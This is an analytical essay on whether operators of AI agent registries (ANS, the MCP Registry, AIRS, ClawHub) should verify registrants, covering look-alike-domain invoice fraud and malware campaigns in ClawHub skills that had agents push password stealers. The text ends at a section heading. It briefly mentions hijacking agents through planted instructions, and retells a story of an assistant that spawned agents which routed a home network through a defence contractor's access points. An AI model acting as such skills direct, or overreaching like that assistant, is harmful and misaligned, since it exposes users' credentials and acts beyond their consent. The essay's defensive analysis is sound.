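# Should operators of agent registries vet the people who register agents?

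## What agent registries do and what vetting would involve

An agent registry records AI agents, or the tools and skills they use, so that others can find them and check details about them. Most registries are new, and several exist only as drafts. One of the more advanced, the Agent Name Service (ANS), gives agents names that other software can verify. The Linux Foundation (2026) adopted it on 10 November 2026 with the support of 11 organisations. The policy question is whether registry operators should find out who is registering, and what they should do with that information.

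An AI agent is software that accepts a task in ordinary language and carries it out for its user. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services, gives finding, booking, buying and appealing as typical tasks. Agents also call other programs, start helper agents and act across company boundaries, mostly without a person watching each step. They have no legal personhood, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out, so a person or an organisation must be responsible for what an agent does.

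Developers usually install each agent or tool by hand, or write its address into the code. This method does not scale, so agents need another way to find one another. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) expect there to be thousands or millions of agents. Their *ARD Specification* proposes a way to search across registries so that software can look up agents when it needs them, much as search engines find web pages.

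Finding an agent is of little use if nobody can tell who owns it. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the web has no shared way to prove who owns an agent or who answers for it. Identification is not much better inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while the rest ran them on shared access keys or on credentials meant for humans. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) suggests that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent overspends or leaks a confidential file, someone has to work out who bears the loss.

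### What an entry holds

The entry described in the draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) is fairly typical. It must include a domain name, a version number, a display name, at least one address where other software can reach the agent, and a certificate request containing the agent's public key. Whoever holds the matching private key can prove to a stranger that they are the party in the entry. A short description and a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations, are optional. The version number matters because the software behind a name can change while the name stays the same.

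Other registries hold less. The MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers that connect language models to tools and data, stores information about the software but not the code itself, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025). The publishers write that information themselves. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, has proposed a registry that holds even less. It would be a list of web addresses where anyone can fetch agents' public keys, and anyone could compile one. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes a registry, AIRS, that deliberately keeps the operator's contact details out of the central record.

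Some registries are private. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, is a directory that a company uses for its own agents. The company already knows, or can easily find out, which of its staff added an entry. Vetting becomes a hard question when a registry lets strangers register agents.

### The chain of intermediaries

A registry is one of several businesses that stand between the person who runs an agent and the party that deals with it. Each business has a different part of the information about the agent and the person who runs it.

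| Party | What it supplies | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The language model behind the agent | The customer account, and the prompts and outputs that pass through its servers |
| Cloud host | The computers on which the agent runs | The account, the bills, and patterns of traffic and use |
| Domain registrar | The domain name | The name, the contact details on file and the payment for it |
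| Registry | The entry by which others find or check the agent | The entry and the account behind it |
| Payment firm | The transfer of money | Payer, payee, amount and account history |
| Relying party | Nothing; it uses the entry to decide whether to deal with the agent | The messages it exchanges with the agent, and what comes of them |

The chain can have gaps. If someone runs an openly available model on a personal computer, no model provider or cloud host is watching. Agents can also skip the registry. Loosemore warns that some will work through a customer's ordinary browser session, where the service may be unable to tell them from the customer.

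Registry operators see little of what even registered agents do. Once two agents have found each other, they usually talk directly. Under the ANS draft, they can keep connecting while the registry is offline. The MCP Registry's operators may not even see who looks up an entry, because client applications copy the catalogue and answer their own users from the copy. An operator can fetch an agent's published description again and compare it with the original, but that will not reveal a fraudulent message sent to one customer. Operators have to learn of misuse from others, generally a victim, a researcher or another firm in the chain.

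A registry may also be several organisations. Courtney and colleagues separate the body that registers an agent from the services that index it for search, the log that records its history and the firms that score its trustworthiness. A duty on "the operator" would have to specify which of these it applies to, since an agent that disappears from one search index can still be validly registered.

### The $50,000 invoice

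Courtney and colleagues motivate their design with an example of possible fraud. A firm's payment agent gets an order to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The other agent identifies itself with a web address and a valid TLS certificate, the kind of file browsers use to set up encrypted connections to websites. The payment agent must decide whether that agent really belongs to the supplier, because an attacker could have registered a look-alike domain and obtained a valid certificate for it too.

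To get the most common type of certificate, an applicant must pass domain-control validation, an automatic test that they control a domain name. The test does not identify the applicant. For some other certificates, the issuer also checks the organisation, but agents' addresses rarely use these.

The case is awkward for a registry because the attacker passes the technical tests without cheating, by controlling the domain and holding the private key. The only falsehood is the name's suggestion that the attacker is the supplier. When the attacker registers, there may be no victim and no complaint, and by the time a complaint arrives, the money has probably gone.

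Checking the registrant's legal identity would help, but only indirectly. Suppose the registry establishes that a small company owns the look-alike domain. The payment agent still has to receive that company's name and compare it with the supplier's legal name in the payer's accounts. It can't make that comparison if the registry keeps the name private or the payer has no reliable record of whom it owes.

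In the draft's second problem, the genuine supplier passes a security audit and later changes the model behind its agent without telling anyone. The software sending invoices is then no longer the software that was audited. Identity checks don't catch this, because the certificate is still valid and the owner hasn't changed.

### Five duties under one word

"Vetting" covers identity verification, screening, refusal, suspension and reporting. People who argue about vetting often mean only one or two of these, and the five require very different things of an operator.

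Identity verification means checking that a registrant is a particular real person or legal entity. The operator compares an identity document or company record with an independent source. Software can do much of the work, but staff have to handle foreign paperwork and names that do not match. The operator also has to protect any documents it keeps. It can make the check a condition of its contract, but access to official records depends on the state. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for China, would send individuals to the police ministry's identity service and companies to the market regulator's database. Each person would go through this once and then link any number of agents to the result.

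An operator screens by comparing a registrant or a submission with lists, rules or risk signals, before or after accepting it. The lists might contain sanctioned persons, banned accounts, known malware or the names of companies that fraudsters often imitate. In the invoice case, a crude comparison of domain names could be more useful than a passport scan, since it might flag the resemblance before anyone pays. It would also flag many innocent people with similar names, and someone would have to clear them. An operator needs no special legal power to consult a public list, but swapping lists of banned customers with competitors raises questions about privacy and possibly competition.

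Refusal requires a published standard, staff to apply it and somebody to hear appeals, but little data beyond the results of the earlier checks. A private operator can usually write its right to refuse into its terms. Refusal matters more once relying parties treat registration as proof of good character. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticizes Cloudflare on these grounds, arguing that new and niche agents start at a disadvantage if the accepted signal of a good agent comes from one network's registry. Agent Community promotes a rival standard, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the point still holds. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* raises a similar worry about the company's plan for an index of agents that it verifies and approves.

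Suspension depends on evidence of conduct, which a registry mostly lacks. The Model Context Protocol project relies on community members to flag bad entries, which maintainers can then remove from public view. Staff have to assess such reports quickly and spot the malicious ones, because a false complaint is an easy way to get a competitor suspended. The legal basis for suspension is normally an acceptable-use policy, the contract terms that set out prohibited conduct and its consequences. Relying parties also need to use an up-to-date copy of the registry and check that certificates are still valid, or the suspended agent will carry on trading.

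Reporting means sending information about a registrant to the authorities or to another firm. The operator needs a threshold for reporting, a recipient, useful records, and staff who can judge a suspicion without seeing the underlying messages. Legal power matters most here. The law requires banks to file suspicious activity reports, which are confidential reports about suspect transactions. An operator without such a duty needs its own lawful basis for disclosing personal data, and may face a claim from a registrant it reported wrongly.

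### How an identity check might reduce harm

One way vetting can work is by deterrence. A fraudster who has handed over a real name may decide that the $50,000 is not worth the risk. This works only if the fraudster expects somebody to trace the fraud and be able to act on what they find. A registrant has less to fear in a country that will not cooperate, or when using a straw registrant, a real person or company whose identity serves as cover for somebody else.

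A check can also help after a fraud, because the victim or the police can ask the registry who opened the account and start from a person instead of a domain name. The registry can otherwise keep the name confidential. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes this kind of arrangement, in which investigators could trace an agent to the human behind it but the other party to a transaction ordinarily could not. Tracing does not by itself recover the money, and if the account was opened with stolen documents, it leads to the person they were stolen from.

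The remaining mechanism is keeping out repeat offenders. Banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another in five minutes. A check tied to the person makes the ban effective, provided that identities are hard to obtain. Drake pursues the same goal without collecting names, by requiring a separate physical chip or security token for each identity at the highest levels of assurance. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that reusing one identity check for many agents, as in the Chinese proposal, gives weaker protection against straw principals than checking again for every agent. A ban at one registry also has no effect at another unless the two share information. Abuse could move from a registry that tightens its rules to one that does not (displacement), since the ANS draft would let any organisation run a registration service.

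None of these mechanisms requires the operator to know what a registrant is planning. An identity check cannot reveal that, since a first-time fraudster can have a genuine passport and no record. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares having an identity layer to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door.

An agent may also behave in ways its owner did not intend. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential certifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An outsider can also hijack an honest owner's agent by planting instructions in text that the agent reads. Similarly, Drake points out that a secure chip protects the key from copying, but malware on the same machine may still be able to use it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore treats proof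 of identity and delegated authority separately from any claim about reliability.

### Three positions

The most demanding position is to vet everyone. *How to Count AIs* would have the law require registration for agents that take economically significant actions, and require businesses to check those agents' credentials much as banks check customers. Businesses that failed to do so might share liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the business's point of view, arguing that an organisation that accepts an unregistered customer agent knows nothing about its counterparty. The burden would fall on people with good reasons for discretion. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Software can be identified as an agent without identifying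 its user, but the information that services exchange to establish trust could allow a person's activities to be linked across all of them.

A second camp would vet by risk. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) sets out "Know Your Agent" checks for payments, which cover, among other things, who is responsible for an agent, what it is able and allowed to do, and who can stop it. Permission then depends on the mandate, product, jurisdiction and level of risk. A registry using this approach would check a weather tool lightly and an agent that issues invoices more thoroughly. But registries sort agents largely by what registrants write about them, and the fraudster in the invoice case has good reason to describe the agent as a harmless tool.

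The last position is that registries should verify only names and leave judgement to relying parties. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* says that the service establishes identity and applications decide what a peer may do. Drake also leaves decisions about behaviour to relying parties. This has some merit, because the relying party, unlike the registry, sees the transaction. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible, and a receipt. A cap below $50,000, or a call to the supplier on a number already on file, could stop the false invoice whatever the registry knew. But this approach requires every relying party to be careful, including small firms that adopted agents so that nobody would have to check invoices.

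## Agent registries that check a name but not a person

Most public agent registries that exist or are close to launch follow the last of these positions. ANS, the MCP Registry and AIRS require registrants to prove that they control something, such as a domain name, a GitHub account or a cryptographic key, but not to prove who they are.

### How an ANS registration works

Courtney and colleagues use a customer support agent at support.example.com, version 1.5.0, as the running example in their draft. The company that hosts the agent applies to a registration authority, an organisation that checks applications and arranges certificates.

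The authority then checks that the applicant controls the domain, a step called domain-control validation. It sends the applicant a random value, and the applicant must publish a response in the domain's DNS records (DNS is the internet's directory of names) or on its web server. Only someone who controls the domain can do this. Websites already use this procedure, called ACME, to get their certificates. It is automatic, so nobody on the authority's staff has to read the application.

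An applicant who passes gets two certificates. A public certificate authority issues the server certificate, which covers the domain name and works like any website's. GoDaddy, which runs an ANS registry, says this certificate currently lasts 90 days. The identity certificate covers both the domain and the version, in the form ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com. Industry rules forbid public authorities from putting this kind of name in a certificate, so a private authority has to issue the identity certificate. When the agent calls another agent, it presents this certificate, and the other agent can see which version is calling.

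The registration authority then signs a record of all this and adds it to a public log. The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The operator computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeats this with the results until only one is left, and signs that one. Changing any old entry would change the final fingerprint, so anyone with an earlier signed copy could show that the log had been altered. Proving that an entry is in the log takes only the fingerprints along its path to the final one, about 30 for a log of a billion entries.

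Finally, the hosting company adds records to its own DNS so that other agents can see how to connect, where to find the log entry and what the server certificate's fingerprint should be. Courtney and colleagues want the authority's part of activation to take a median of less than two minutes.

The authority repeats the domain check at each renewal. Any change to the agent's code or configuration should get a new version number, a new registration and a new identity certificate, though the company can keep the old version active as long as it likes. These steps depend on the company declaring the change. Independent monitors compare the agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but they don't inspect the model behind the agent. Courtney and colleagues leave that gap to future work on proving what software is running.

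An authority revokes a registration when the agent retires, when the domain passes to someone else or when the domain check keeps failing. If monitors report that an agent's records no longer match the log, the authority has to wait for more than one report and confirm the mismatch itself before it can publish a reversible notice, which leads search services to drop the agent. These are all signs that someone has tampered with an entry or lost control of it. The draft has no procedure for complaints that a properly registered agent has cheated someone, and it leaves dispute arbitration to a later paper.

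### From legal entity to domain name

Huang, Narajala and colleagues' original design in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) also required the registration authority to validate the registrant's legal entity and check applications against the registry's policies, possibly with human review.

All four also worked on the April 2026 draft, whose new lead author is Scott Courtney of GoDaddy. The legal check is no longer part of the minimum, which they describe as "intentionally low". Registrants can still add a certificate whose issuer checked the organisation, a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), or even a biometric link to a person. These would raise the agent's score with a Trust Index, a separate rating service. Agent Name Service's specification for such services has three grades, Basic, Verified and Premium, for how thoroughly the operator has been vetted. So the designers still expect some vetting,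 but it is optional and outside firms assess it.

The format of the names may be part of the explanation. In 2025 a name contained the provider's name as plain text, for example "AcmeCorp", so somebody had to check that the applicant really was AcmeCorp. The 2026 format uses a domain name instead, and the domain system already records who controls it. This is much easier to check but less informative, especially for agents on shared platforms. If a platform registers an agent for a customer under the platform's own domain, the registry's provider number identifies the platform, and the customer may appear only in the optional LEI field.

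GoDaddy also has a commercial interest, because it sells domain names and would benefit from a standard that requires one for every agent, but not from a slow legal check at sign-up. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, validation is automated for domains held with the company, while owners of other domains have to complete the DNS challenge. This commercial interest doesn't make the design wrong, since almost every company already has a domain and knows how to manage it. As a registrar, GoDaddy also holds its domain customers' contact and payment details, and contract rules already oblige registrars to act on some kinds of abuse. When it runs an agent registry, GoDaddy could therefore know much more about a registrant than ANS requires.

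The April draft lapsed in October, and the specification now consists of seven documents under the Linux Foundation. The foundation lists their subjects as naming, registration and versioning, DNS publication, auditing of the public log, integrity monitoring, and authentication between agents. The list does not include establishing a registrant's legal identity, which suggests that the low minimum remains. According to Agent Name Service, the documents are still drafts, so this could change.

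In its June announcement, the Linux Foundation (2026) went further and said that ANS would let people verify who an agent represents and whether its code remains unchanged. But under the April rules, a basic registration shows only that somebody controls the domain and which version they declared. A relying party that went by the announcement could easily think that the registry had done a legal check.

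### The look-alike supplier

Courtney and colleagues acknowledge in their invoice example that domain checks are weak, but their registration process doesn't fix this. Anyone who owns the look-alike domain can get both certificates and enter the log.

The draft also defines three levels of verification for whoever is checking an agent. Bronze means they checked the certificate, Silver means they also compared it with the domain's DNS record, and Gold means they also found the registration in the log. An attacker who configures the look-alike domain properly can pass all three, so the payment agent could complete a Gold-level check and still be talking to the wrong company. The level only describes which checks were done, but a finance department that sees "Gold" next to an invoice may take it as a rating of the agent.

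ANS does stop a different fraud, in which someone who doesn't control the supplier's real domain poses as the agent there. If the payer has that exact domain on file, its agent can reject every other name, and the certificates make the comparison reliable. The payer is still vulnerable when it first deals with a new supplier, or when it gets a message saying that an existing one has changed its details.

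A Trust Index could help with these cases by building up a history for each domain, since a recently bought look-alike would have none. But a new supplier would have none either, so a payer that refused every agent without a record would turn away honest start-ups. The LEI field looks more promising, because the payer could compare the code with the one in its accounts. LEIs are public, though, and an attacker could copy the supplier's into the form unless the authority checked it. The draft mentions a separate check of organisational identity "when applicable" but doesn't describe it.

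### What the permanent log means for privacy

After a fraud, the log would show when the attacker registered the agent and which authority ran the domain check. The entries would be permanent, and anyone could read an agent's whole history without logging in. In the draft's example, an entry holds the domain, the agent's display name and version, a provider number, the LEI and details of the certificates.

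A company will rarely mind this, but someone who runs an agent at a domain containing their own name might, because every new version adds a dated log entry and retiring the agent removes none of them. The draft's privacy section covers concealing searches and hiding an agent's hostname from people watching the network, but not erasing log entries. In the European Union, people can in some circumstances demand the erasure of their personal data, and a log operator there would have to reconcile that right with a system built to make erasure detectable. Public certificate authorities already publish the certificates they issue for websites, so the only new information ANS reveals is that the domain hosts an agent, along with the agent's display name and version history.

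Identity verification need not make this worse. The log contains a provider number, and the authority keeps the matching legal name in a separate record that it can edit. Courtney and colleagues included this so that a company could change its name without re-registering thousands of agents. The same arrangement would let an operator verify a person, keep the result confidential and delete it later, all without changing the log. Writing names, or codes that lead straight to them, into the log is the danger.

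### The MCP Registry's moderation policy

The official MCP Registry checks names in a similar way. Each server's name starts with a domain written in reverse, as in com.example/server, or with a GitHub account, as in io.github.username/server, and the registry lets only the holder of that domain or account publish under it. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and opening an account takes little more than an email address.

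In their moderation policy, the MCP Registry's maintainers tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", because a community project has little capacity for it. They will remove illegal content (including obscene material, copyright violations and hacking tools), malware whatever its purpose, spam, and servers that don't work at all. Their examples of spam include one server submitted many times under different names, and a server that returns only marketing copy.

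They leave buggy servers, duplicates and adult content alone. They also leave servers with security vulnerabilities, which is harder to defend, since an attacker can do as much damage through a careless developer's server as through a malicious one. But finding vulnerabilities takes skilled work, and a rule against them that nobody had time to enforce might give users false confidence.

When the MCP Registry launched, Model Context Protocol (2025) listed impersonation of legitimate services as something community members could report. The registry's *Terms of Service* also forbid publishers to imply a false affiliation with somebody else. Yet the moderation policy doesn't list impersonation as a ground for removal. Maintainers would probably remove a blatant fake anyway, but the publisher of a borderline one could reasonably argue that the policy doesn't cover it.

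The MCP Registry asks anyone who finds a malicious server to report it to the site that hosts the code and to open an issue on the registry's GitHub page. If the maintainers agree that the server is malicious, they mark it as deleted. Its details normally remain available through the registry's API, and marketplaces that copy the catalogue may then drop it from their own lists. The maintainers expect marketplaces to update about once an hour, so a deleted server can stay listed for a while, or indefinitely if a marketplace ignores the change. The moderation policy covers only servers and has no rule for banning the people who publish them.

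Publishers also appeal through GitHub, by opening an issue that names the server and explains why it doesn't meet the criteria for removal. The policy sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't provide for a second reviewer. The issues are public, so outsiders can see whether the maintainers act fairly, but a publisher accused of malware may not want to respond in front of potential customers.

Most screening, if there is any, happens outside the registry. Package registries such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub hold the code and scan it, and marketplaces and other registries that draw on its catalogue can add their own scans, ratings and selection. This division of labour is sensible for software that users download, but the registry also accepts remote servers, which run on the publisher's machines and are listed as a web address. These servers have no package for npm to scan, which leaves only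 the checks a marketplace chooses to make. The publisher can also change the software at any time.

### AIRS and scarce hardware

Domains and GitHub accounts are cheap enough for one person to register agents in bulk. In the October 2026 draft of AIRS, Drake tries to prevent this by tying identities to physical hardware. Many computers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds a secret key. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key. To enrol an agent at the top level of assurance, a registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate and sends a challenge that only that chip can answer. The central registry stores a fingerprint of the chip's key and refuses any chip that already backs another identity. The next level down works similarly but uses the serial number of a smart card or security token.

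A chip's registration is permanent, even if the agent shuts down. Someone who buys a second-hand computer may therefore be unable to use its chip to register their own agent.

At these two levels, a thousand identities require a thousand devices. If a suitable token costs $50, a thousand would cost $50,000, which should deter most spammers. That expense would not prevent the invoice fraud, because the attacker needs only one identity and stands to gain $50,000.

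Drake claims this scarcity only for the top two of five levels. Cloud providers can create virtual chips on demand, and the lowest level accepts an ordinary software key. Many honest agents run in the cloud, so they would end up at the lower levels, together with anyone registering in bulk.

The scheme also depends on registrars, the competing firms that would enrol agents. Drake concedes that a dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints and pass off software keys as hardware, and that the central index could not detect this. The remedies are audits and loss of accreditation, so AIRS involves vetting registrars rather than the people who register agents. The body that would accredit them doesn't exist yet, and an interim operator runs the registry until it does.

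AIRS strictly separates identity from behaviour. The central record cannot include an agent's display name, capabilities, certifications or reputation, though other services can attach such claims to the agent's permanent identifier. A high hardware level is not evidence of good conduct.

No registrar, operator or governing body can revoke an agent's identity or give it to someone else. Only the holder of the agent's key can shut it down. If a registrar loses its accreditation, its agents keep their identities and choose another registrar. They can also leave a registrar without its consent, unless they have opted into a lock. A registrar that disapproved of a customer's conduct could do little about it, and the customer could move to a competitor.

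The governing body could take away only a handle, the optional readable name that stands in for an identifier of 20 random consonants. If someone successfully disputes a handle, it disappears for good and nobody else can have it, so there is no profit in registering other people's names to sell to them. The fake supplier could lose a misleading handle and carry on under the same identifier. But the identifier's permanence also works against the fraudster, because a business that lost money to the agent could block that identifier forever.

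### The case for restraint

The registries differ in what an expelled or unwelcome registrant would need in order to return.

| Registry | What the registrant proves | Who can end a registration | What it takes to start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS (April 2026 draft) | Control of a domain | The registration authority, for retirement, a change of control or failed domain checks | Another domain |
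| MCP Registry | Control of a domain or GitHub account | The maintainers, for illegal content, malware, spam or a server that doesn't work | A new server name, and perhaps a new account |
| AIRS, top two levels | Possession of an unused chip or token | Only the holder | Another chip or token |
| AIRS, lowest level | Possession of a software key | Only the holder | Another key, at no cost |

Cost is the most practical argument for leaving things this way. Courtney and colleagues want a registration authority to handle 1,000 registrations an hour. If a staff member spent ten minutes on each, about 167 people would have to work at once. An authority could greatly reduce this by checking each company once instead of for every version, but the work would still be far beyond the volunteers who run the MCP Registry, and somebody would have to pay for it. Drake insists that a basic identity should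 be free, which thorough identity checks would make difficult.

Low requirements also help competition. Under the ANS draft, any organisation can run a registration authority, a log or a rating service, and relying parties can choose whose ratings to trust. A legal duty to verify everyone would favour companies that already hold identity records for millions of customers. It would also make registration harder for applicants from countries with poor company records.

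AIRS shows a limit to this argument. Drake allows many registrars but only one central registry, because with several registries a chip could get a new identity from each. Making identities scarce requires some central control, and ANS gives up that scarcity for an open market.

This also helps explain the lack of a revocation power. If a single registry could cancel identities, governments, litigants and angry competitors could all pressure it to do so, and an agent whose identity was wrongly cancelled would lose its history and be cut off everywhere. When relying parties decide for themselves, an agent wrongly rejected by one of them loses only that customer. The drawback is that a fraudster can also target relying parties one at a time, at least until they start sharing information.

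### Mandatory credentials

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, don't think voluntary checks will be enough. They point out in *How to Count AIs* that a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check its credentials. Deceptive agents can also present false credentials. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, want anonymity, and others would rather not pay for a check that might lose them a sale.

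One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which identifiable humans would own and AI agents would run. A public register would hold the company's cryptographic keys. It could also record limits on each agent's authority, such as a ban on committing the company to more than $10,000 or on acting after a certain date. Agents would meet the proposed registration duty by presenting an A-corp's credentials. Businesses that didn't check these credentials would share liability. Other penalties might include excluding unregistered agents from the financial system and bringing criminal charges for using fraudulent credentials.

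The owner's name would stay confidential, as a credit card customer's does. The shop confirms that the card is valid, and the bank discloses the cardholder's details only if a legal process requires it. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

This is a good answer to the problem of lazy or complicit businesses, which ANS and AIRS do not address. Even excellent verification by a registry makes no difference if nobody uses it. The pedestrian would also benefit, since investigators could trace the vehicle's agent to an owner. The point about false credentials is a weaker argument for checking legal identities, because existing cryptography already exposes a forged certificate to anyone who checks it.

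In the invoice case, the payer's agent would ask for a credential, but the attacker could present a valid one belonging to the attacker's own A-corp. Limits on authority might not help either. If the payer's agent had a recorded limit of $10,000, the recipient would be expected to notice a payment above it, and here the recipient is the thief. A bank handling the payment could catch it if the bank also had to check the limit. After the fraud, the police would have an owner to look for, which a basic ANS registration would not give them. The usefulness of that lead would depend on how carefully the register had checked the owner.

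The proposal also restores the power that Drake removes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want the law to let the state confiscate an A-corp's assets and dissolve it. Supporters of AIRS would rightly see this as a central kill switch, though the state would hold it and its use could presumably be appealed in court. Which design looks safer depends largely on whether one worries more about fraudsters staying in business or governments misusing the register.

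### Knowing who an agent is and deciding whether to admit it

Reyzelman points out that knowing who is requesting access doesn't settle whether to grant it. This applies to the mandatory scheme as much as to the voluntary ones.

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story in which someone agrees to let an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant brings in a swarm of other agents, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through nearby access points, including a defence contractor's. The user meant no harm and only vaguely understood what was going on. Every agent could have carried a valid credential that led to a respectable owner, and a check at the contractor's network would then have found nothing wrong with any of them.

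Registry designers largely accept this. The ANS draft leaves outside auditors to assess whether the operator is well run, and rating services to track the agent's behavior using records such as completed payments and disputes. Drake likewise warns that secure hardware does not attest to the agent's software or its operator's intentions.

Identity is still useful despite this objection, because it lets operators keep a record of each agent's behavior. That record can probably inform a decision to admit an agent, even if identity alone cannot. Similarly, a shopkeeper can't read a customer's mind but can remember who paid last time. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib go further with the speculative argument that an A-corp's own assets would give the agents running it a reason to behave, since a fine would leave them with less to spend on their goals.

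A record is only useful against an operator who can't easily get rid of it. Under ANS, ratings accumulate against a domain, so an operator with bad ratings can buy another domain and start again without them. A rating service could connect the two domains if both registrations carried the same LEI, but the field is optional, and operators with something to hide have little reason to fill it in. Relying parties could treat a blank field as a warning sign, but they would then also turn away hobbyists who have never needed an LEI.

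## ClawHub: how an open registry of agent skills responded to malware

ANS and AIRS are too new for anyone to have attacked them on a large scale, so it is hard to tell how well their rules would work. OpenClaw, the project that runs ClawHub, says people tried to publish known malware there as soon as it opened, and ClawHub's rules have changed several times since.

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts. It lists skills, not agents. A skill is a set of written instructions, in a file called SKILL.md, that tells the agent how to do a task such as summarising videos. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the agent loads the full text of a skill when it decides that the skill would help. The instructions can then direct it to read files, run commands or send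 messages. Only about a fifth of the skills in the paper's data included any other files, and about a tenth included code, so most consisted only of instructions.

ClawHub is still the closest real-world evidence on vetting at an agent registry. Strangers can register and publish skills that other people's agents rely on, and the site has drawn many attackers. The main difference is that ClawHub stores the skills, so its operators can read them before anyone uses them. Scanning should therefore work better at ClawHub than at a registry like ANS, which never holds the agents.

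### A week-old account

During the first attacks, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Nobody checked who was behind the account. The age requirement stops a banned publisher from returning the same day with a new account, but it does little against someone who has opened several in advance, since accounts are free.

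ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported on 4 February that the developers had acknowledged that they couldn't review the submissions in time.

The minimum account age seems to have gone up since. An undated publishing guide on ClawHub lists an error message for GitHub accounts less than 14 days old. Release notes of 3 June show that ClawHub (2026) was still fixing its account-age check, so it had kept the rule after scanning began.

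### The campaigns of early 2026

Koi (2026), a company that sells protection against this kind of software, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as wallet trackers, video tools and the like. Their professional-looking documentation told users to first install another program, which stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Of the other six, two hid a backdoor in code that otherwise worked, and one stole the agent's saved credentials.

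*MalSkillBench* (2026) found the fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, attackers also gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their own download counts and ratings. A user who chose by popularity could therefore end up worse off than one who chose at random.

Estimates of how common the malware was varied by source and date. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, cites Bitdefender's estimate of about 17% for the first few weeks. *ClawdPwned* audited a catalogue almost as large as Koi's first one and judged only 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim from Cisco that more than 800 malicious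 skills made up roughly 20% of the registry. That doesn't fit Koi's figures, since 800 skills would be 20% of a registry of only 4,000.

Later counts are lower. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, scanned 66,157 skills collected on 20 April. They tested the 2,473 flagged skills in an isolated environment, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. They also cite an audit by the security company Snyk that confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, a few of which came from another registry. The *Technical Report* (2026) on that work warns that nobody had time to review everything the detectors flagged, and that a skill republished under a new name counts again.

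*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted only skills whose malicious behaviour the researchers had verified. It found 157 among 98,380 skills on two other registries, which mostly index skills from public code repositories.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Researcher validated each finding |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% | Continued scanning |
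| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | "Likely malicious" against a standard list of risks |
| *Technical Report* | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Confirmed by hand, with some flags unreviewed |
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% | Scanner, test runs and manual review |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | ClawHub's automated verdict |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% | Verified behaviour, on other registries |

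Growth explains much of the decline, because the catalogue became more than twenty times larger while most of the malware came from a few early campaigns. The row for 31 May is the weakest measure of prevalence. Koc and colleagues (two from the OpenClaw Foundation and four from NVIDIA) say that the labels are automated decisions and that their work does not estimate how common malicious skills are.

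There were far fewer malicious publishers than malicious skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the security team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to one account. This total is hard to reconcile with Koi's 341 unless it includes removed skills or repeated copies. But other counts also show that a few accounts published most of the skills. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, and two published 552 (88%) of the 627 that Zhao and colleagues confirmed.

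*Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that, without verified identities, nobody could have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance. That is true when an account registers, but once it has uploaded its fiftieth near-identical skill, an operator can see that something is wrong without checking the owner's identity. Limiting how much a new account can publish would have slowed these campaigns a lot without requiring personal data.

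### What ClawHub changed

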